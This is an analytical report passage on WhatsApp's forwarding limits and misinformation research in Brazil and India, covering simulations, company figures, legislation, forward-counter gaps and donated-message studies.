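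A quarantine would also have to be quick. In the Indian real-time run, 60% of users had seen the message after 200 minutes, so WhatsApp would have had little more than three hours to notice, judge and block it before most users had seen it.

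## The policy debate after the study, and measurements of real forwarding

### One result, two headlines

The study by Melo and colleagues found that the limit delayed a message without stopping it, so journalists could report the result as good news or bad. MIT Technology Review reported in *Limiting message forwarding on WhatsApp helped slow disinformation* that new research suggested the change was working, though more could be done. Poynter (2019) opened instead by reporting that the limit had been less effective against viral hoaxes than people might have thought. In India, NDTV quoted the researchers on how fast content can spread through public groups.

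Each headline fairly describes part of the result, but both outlets wrote as if the researchers had measured forwarding on WhatsApp itself, when they had simulated it.

Benevenuto told Poynter that the limit of five was just a number WhatsApp had chosen. "No one knows if they tested it", he said. WhatsApp had in fact run a six-month test but had not published figures. Benevenuto accepted that limits could have some effect. He was surprised by how closely the political groups were connected, since his team had assumed that most people couldn't keep up with more than one or two. He also suspected that professionals produced much of the false material. When a candidate did something during the campaign, dozens of memes about it appeared in the monitored groups the next day. If he was right, a forwarding limit would slow the activists who share the memes but have little effect on the people who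 make them.

His example of a rapid surge came from earlier in 2019. Brazil's education minister, Abraham Weintraub, had justified a 30% cut to university budgets by claiming that campuses were full of debauchery and naked people. Within 24 hours, the circulation of old and out-of-context images of nude students at universities rose by 950%, although the limit of five already applied. That is about ten and a half times as many shares, but Poynter gave no starting number, so the absolute increase is unknown. The episode shows that misleading images could still surge under a limit of five, but not how much larger the surge would have been under a limit of 20.

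### WhatsApp's figures

WhatsApp says that nine in ten messages go from one person to another, NDTV reported. The company could use this figure to argue that public groups are a small part of what people do on the app, but the figure counts messages sent, and a group message has many recipients. If the remaining tenth of messages went to groups of only ten people, they would reach as many recipients as all the one-to-one messages together.

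On 7 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WhatsApp wrote that total forwards had fallen by 25% worldwide after its earlier limits. It also announced that users could now forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. The company explained that people were forwarding much more than before, which could feel overwhelming and contribute to misinformation. MIT Technology Review took the 25% drop as a sign that making forwarding slightly harder "seems to have worked".

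Later that month, WhatsApp said in a statement reprinted by 9to5Google (2020) that the number of "highly forwarded messages" had dropped by 70% worldwide. The drop had taken two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

Both figures include forwards of any kind, so a prayer counts the same as a fake cure. The 70% drop is also partly a direct result of the rule. If people had been forwarding such messages to an average of 3.3 chats at a time and the rule cut this to one, the number of forwards would fall by 70% even if just as many people kept forwarding. Some of the lost forwards would have gone to people who received the same message from someone else.

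Still, these are the only figures here that cover all of WhatsApp, including private chats, and 70% is a large drop. It probably means that fewer people received the most heavily forwarded messages. Only further data from the company could show how many fewer people received them and how many of those messages were false.

### The forwarding rule in 2026

WhatsApp later tightened the rule for messages that had been forwarded only a few times. In 2022, WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits* reported that test versions of the app no longer let users send an already forwarded message to more than one group at a time. Melo cites the same restriction from WhatsApp's help pages in his thesis. A shorter description of the rule appears in a paper published in 2026 by Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*: five groups, or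 a single group once a message has been forwarded multiple times. They don't mention the 2022 restriction. Taken together, the accounts give these limits:

| Message | Most chats a user can forward it to at one time |
|---|---|
| Never forwarded before | Five |
| Forwarded through a chain of fewer than five chats | Five, including no more than one group (from 2022) |
| Forwarded through a chain of five or more chats | One |

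The limit in the last row is looser than φ = 1, the strictest limit that Melo simulated, although both allow forwarding to only one chat. The simulated limit applied to everyone from the first share, whereas a message on WhatsApp can spread widely before the one-chat limit applies. If one person in every chat that receives a message forwards it as widely as the rule allows, the message reaches five chats in the first step, 25 in the second and 3,125 in the fifth, and the one-chat limit begins only after that.

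Melo's network consisted only of groups, so the 2022 restriction brings the rule closer to φ = 1. In the same example, the 2020 rule allows all 3,125 chats in the fifth step to be groups, but the 2022 rule allows only 625. The other 2,500 would be chats with individuals.

### Lawmakers and election officials

In May 2020, eight months after the study appeared, Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced Bill 2630 in Brazil's Congress. Supporters called it the Fake News Bill and opponents called it the Censorship Bill. It covered messaging apps and social networks, and its measures included requiring accounts to be identified and making platforms liable for damage from false news. The Senate passed it by 44 votes to 32 on 30 June 2020. It then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, where Google and Telegram campaigned against it in May 2023. The bill and the study both addressed concern about false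 news, but the timing is not evidence that the senators had read the study.

*Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, a later article by Benevenuto's team, describes a partnership with Brazil's Superior Electoral Court to help expose misinformation about the electoral process. The partnership concerned the team's monitoring of public groups, and the court notice the article cites for it dates from 2018, a year before the simulations. The partnership shows that election officials were interested in the team's data, but not that they used the study to set policy.

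The team also notes that WhatsApp suspended 100,000 accounts in Brazil two days after Benevenuto and his co-authors published their 2018 appeal. But Folha de São Paulo reported on bulk messaging the same month, and that report would explain the suspensions at least as well. In India, the government had pressed WhatsApp to act before the study existed. NDTV's coverage brought the findings to the public, but it is not evidence that officials relied on them.

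### What the forward counter misses

WhatsApp's strictest forwarding limit depends on a counter attached to each copy of a message. When someone forwards a copy, the new one has a count one higher. Once a message has passed through a chain of five or more chats, the app adds a double arrow and the label "Forwarded many times", according to WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*.

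The count measures the length of one chain, not how many people have seen the message. If a user forwards a picture to five large groups and nobody there passes it on, hundreds of people may see it, but each copy has a count of one. Melo gives an example where 19 copies of the same item circulate and only one gets the label. The count also starts again when someone sends a fresh copy, because WhatsApp cannot tell that the two encrypted files match.

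Researchers inside a group can match such copies. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024), which Benevenuto also co-authored, did this for about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups devoted to Brazilian politics. When WhatsApp had flagged at least one copy of a message as forwarded many times, 59% of the copies still lacked the flag.

That sentence is easy to misread, but Melo's thesis reports the same percentage and gives the counts behind it. He started with 136,924 distinct images, videos, audio messages and documents that had received the label at least once. Members of the monitored groups had posted these items 1,037,113 times in total, and 612,855 of the posts, or 59%, had no label. (His chapter summary says 69%, which doesn't match the counts.) The 59% therefore excludes posts of items that never received the label, however often people shared them.

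The 59% figure is also not an error rate. A copy early in its chain has no label because its count is still below five, even if another copy of the same picture has been through a much longer chain of forwards. The counter is working as WhatsApp designed it, but a user may take the missing label as a sign that the picture came from someone close to them.

Among the most shared items, those posted more than 100 times in the monitored groups, 14% never received the label, and only 31% had it on more than half of their copies. Audio messages kept the label more often than images did, perhaps because people are more likely to save a picture and send it again.

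The 2024 paper concludes that users can easily get around the limits on purpose. The data are consistent with this but do not show why anyone sent a particular copy. A person who finds a picture on Facebook and posts it on WhatsApp also starts a new chain, without trying to avoid the limits. WhatsApp counts "highly forwarded" messages by the same chains, so whatever the user's motive, replacing a forward with a fresh copy lowers the company's figure while the content keeps spreading. Some of the 70% drop in 2020 may have come from this.

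Benevenuto's team proposes identifying images by their content. The app would store on each phone a list of codes for images that fact-checkers had already examined. When a user was about to send one of them, the app could show a warning or restrict sharing, without passing the image to WhatsApp. This would catch new copies of those images. It would also provide a way to identify suspect content, which was missing from the temporary quarantine that Melo and colleagues suggested in 2019. It would not catch a rumour that nobody had checked yet. Whoever controlled the list could also restrict images for other reasons, so users would need some way of knowing what was on it.

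### Misinformation in donated messages from India

The Brazilian measurements come from public political groups, where people forward far more than elsewhere. In Melo's data, 7% of images and 14% of videos were labelled as forwarded many times. To reach private groups, Chauchard and Garimella, a co-author of the 2019 study, built a tool that lets volunteers donate messages from their own phones. They report in *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) that only about 1% of the messages donated in India and Brazil had this label.

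In a preprint of a paper published in 2026, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) also used donated messages to estimate how far misinformation spreads. The data came from 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India. The researchers picked ten districts at random and ten villages in each, and surveyors recruited volunteers to match each village's mix of ages, castes and religions. The volunteers donated more than five million messages from 5,953 groups, sent between October 2023 and June 2024. Half of the groups had 104 members or more.

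A professional fact-checker then examined 2,019 items labelled as forwarded many times between October and December 2023. The fact-checker classed 401 of them as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda. Another 1,149 were ordinary viral messages, such as greetings, advertisements, religious content and local news.

Liu and colleagues could see when an item appeared in a group but not where it had come from. They inferred the likely routes from the timing, assuming that a group probably received an item from another group where it had appeared shortly before. They then treated these routes as a sample of a larger tree and estimated the shape of the whole tree, assuming that they had observed 2% of the groups. Breadth (b) is the average number of new groups that each group passes the item to, and depth (h) is the number of steps from the first group to the last. Such a tree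 contains 1 + b + b² + … + bʰ groups, or (bʰ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1). The last column below applies this formula to the averages that Liu and colleagues report, so its totals are only rough estimates.

| Type of message | Breadth | Depth | Approximate number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | 770 |
| Ordinary viral messages | 3.47 | 4.77 | 530 |
| Messages the fact-checker did not examine | 2.85 | 4.50 | 170 |

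Small differences in breadth and depth multiply into large differences in reach. Taking group sizes into account, Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages of all three kinds reach about five times as many people as normal messages. However, the fact-checker only looked at items that people had already forwarded many times, so the harmful messages were bound to have spread further than average. Ordinary viral messages are a fairer comparison, and harmful messages reach an estimated audience nearly twice as large as theirs.

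Even this smaller gap is uncertain. The order of the categories stayed the same when the researchers assumed they had observed anywhere from 1% to 5% of the groups. But when they tested the method on artificial data, it overestimated the depth of shorter trees by 17% to 25%, an error many times larger than the 0.09 steps that separate misinformation from ordinary viral messages. The method also assumes that every group was equally likely to be sampled, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption.

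The study cannot measure the effect of forwarding limits, because both the five-chat and the one-chat limits were in force throughout and it has no comparison data from before the limits or from users without them. The fact that every breadth is below five does not show that the limit was working, because breadth describes what a whole group passes on. Ten members of one group could each forward an item to five other groups, so breadth could exceed five even with the limit in place.

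The strictest limit, which restricts forwarding to one chat, affects few messages. About 74,000 of the donated messages, or roughly 1.5%, had been forwarded five or more times in a row. The items the fact-checker examined included almost three ordinary viral messages for every piece of misinformation. The limit therefore slows some false stories that spread unusually far, but also a larger number of ordinary messages such as good-morning greetings and advertisements.

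### Whether seeing less misinformation changes belief

If a forwarding limit keeps false stories from some people, they might believe fewer of them. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers randomly chose some participants to turn off automatic downloads of images, videos and audio for three weeks. Those participants could still tap a file to open it, but the researchers asked them not to and monitored whether they complied. All participants took a survey a few days after the election.

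The participants who had turned off downloads remembered fewer of the false rumours that had circulated during the campaign, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small to medium effect. They also remembered less of the true news, but that reduction was considerably smaller. Yet on average they were no better at judging which rumours were false, and their political polarisation and well-being did not change.

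The average combined opposite results from two groups. People who normally received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received any became worse. The first group more closely resembles the members of the political groups that Benevenuto's team monitored, so a limit might help most where misinformation is most common. But people who join an experiment may be more willing to change their minds than committed activists are.

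Ventura and colleagues tested the effect of turning off media downloads, not of a forwarding limit. Their participants saw less, but friends and relatives still received everything and could tell them about it. A forwarding limit acts on everyone at once and lasts for years, so its effect on belief could be larger. But turning off media downloads probably reduces what one person sees much more than a forwarding limit does. If doing so for three weeks did not change the average participant's beliefs, modestly delaying the same messages is unlikely to change them much before an election.

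### WhatsApp and the 2026 election

Brazil's next presidential election came in October 2026. The measurements above all predate it, so they don't show how much misinformation spread on WhatsApp during the campaign. The nearest evidence is from the previous election. *From Fake News to Real Protests* examines 13 million messages from 1,444 Brazilian political groups between July 2022 and January 2023, and states that abuse of WhatsApp continued despite the forwarding restrictions.

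WhatsApp had made its forwarding rules much stricter since 2018, but it had also raised the maximum group size from 256 members to 1,024 and introduced communities, which let users share messages across several groups at once. Benevenuto's team argues that, with such features, some of the restrictions are "just for the sake of appearances".

For new messages, the numbers support the critics. A user who forwards one to five full groups of 1,024 can reach 5,120 members, the same number as with 20 full groups of 256 in 2018. The criticism is too harsh for messages that have already been forwarded many times. In 2018 a user could send one of these to 5,120 people at once, but the one-chat limit now allows at most a single group of 1,024.
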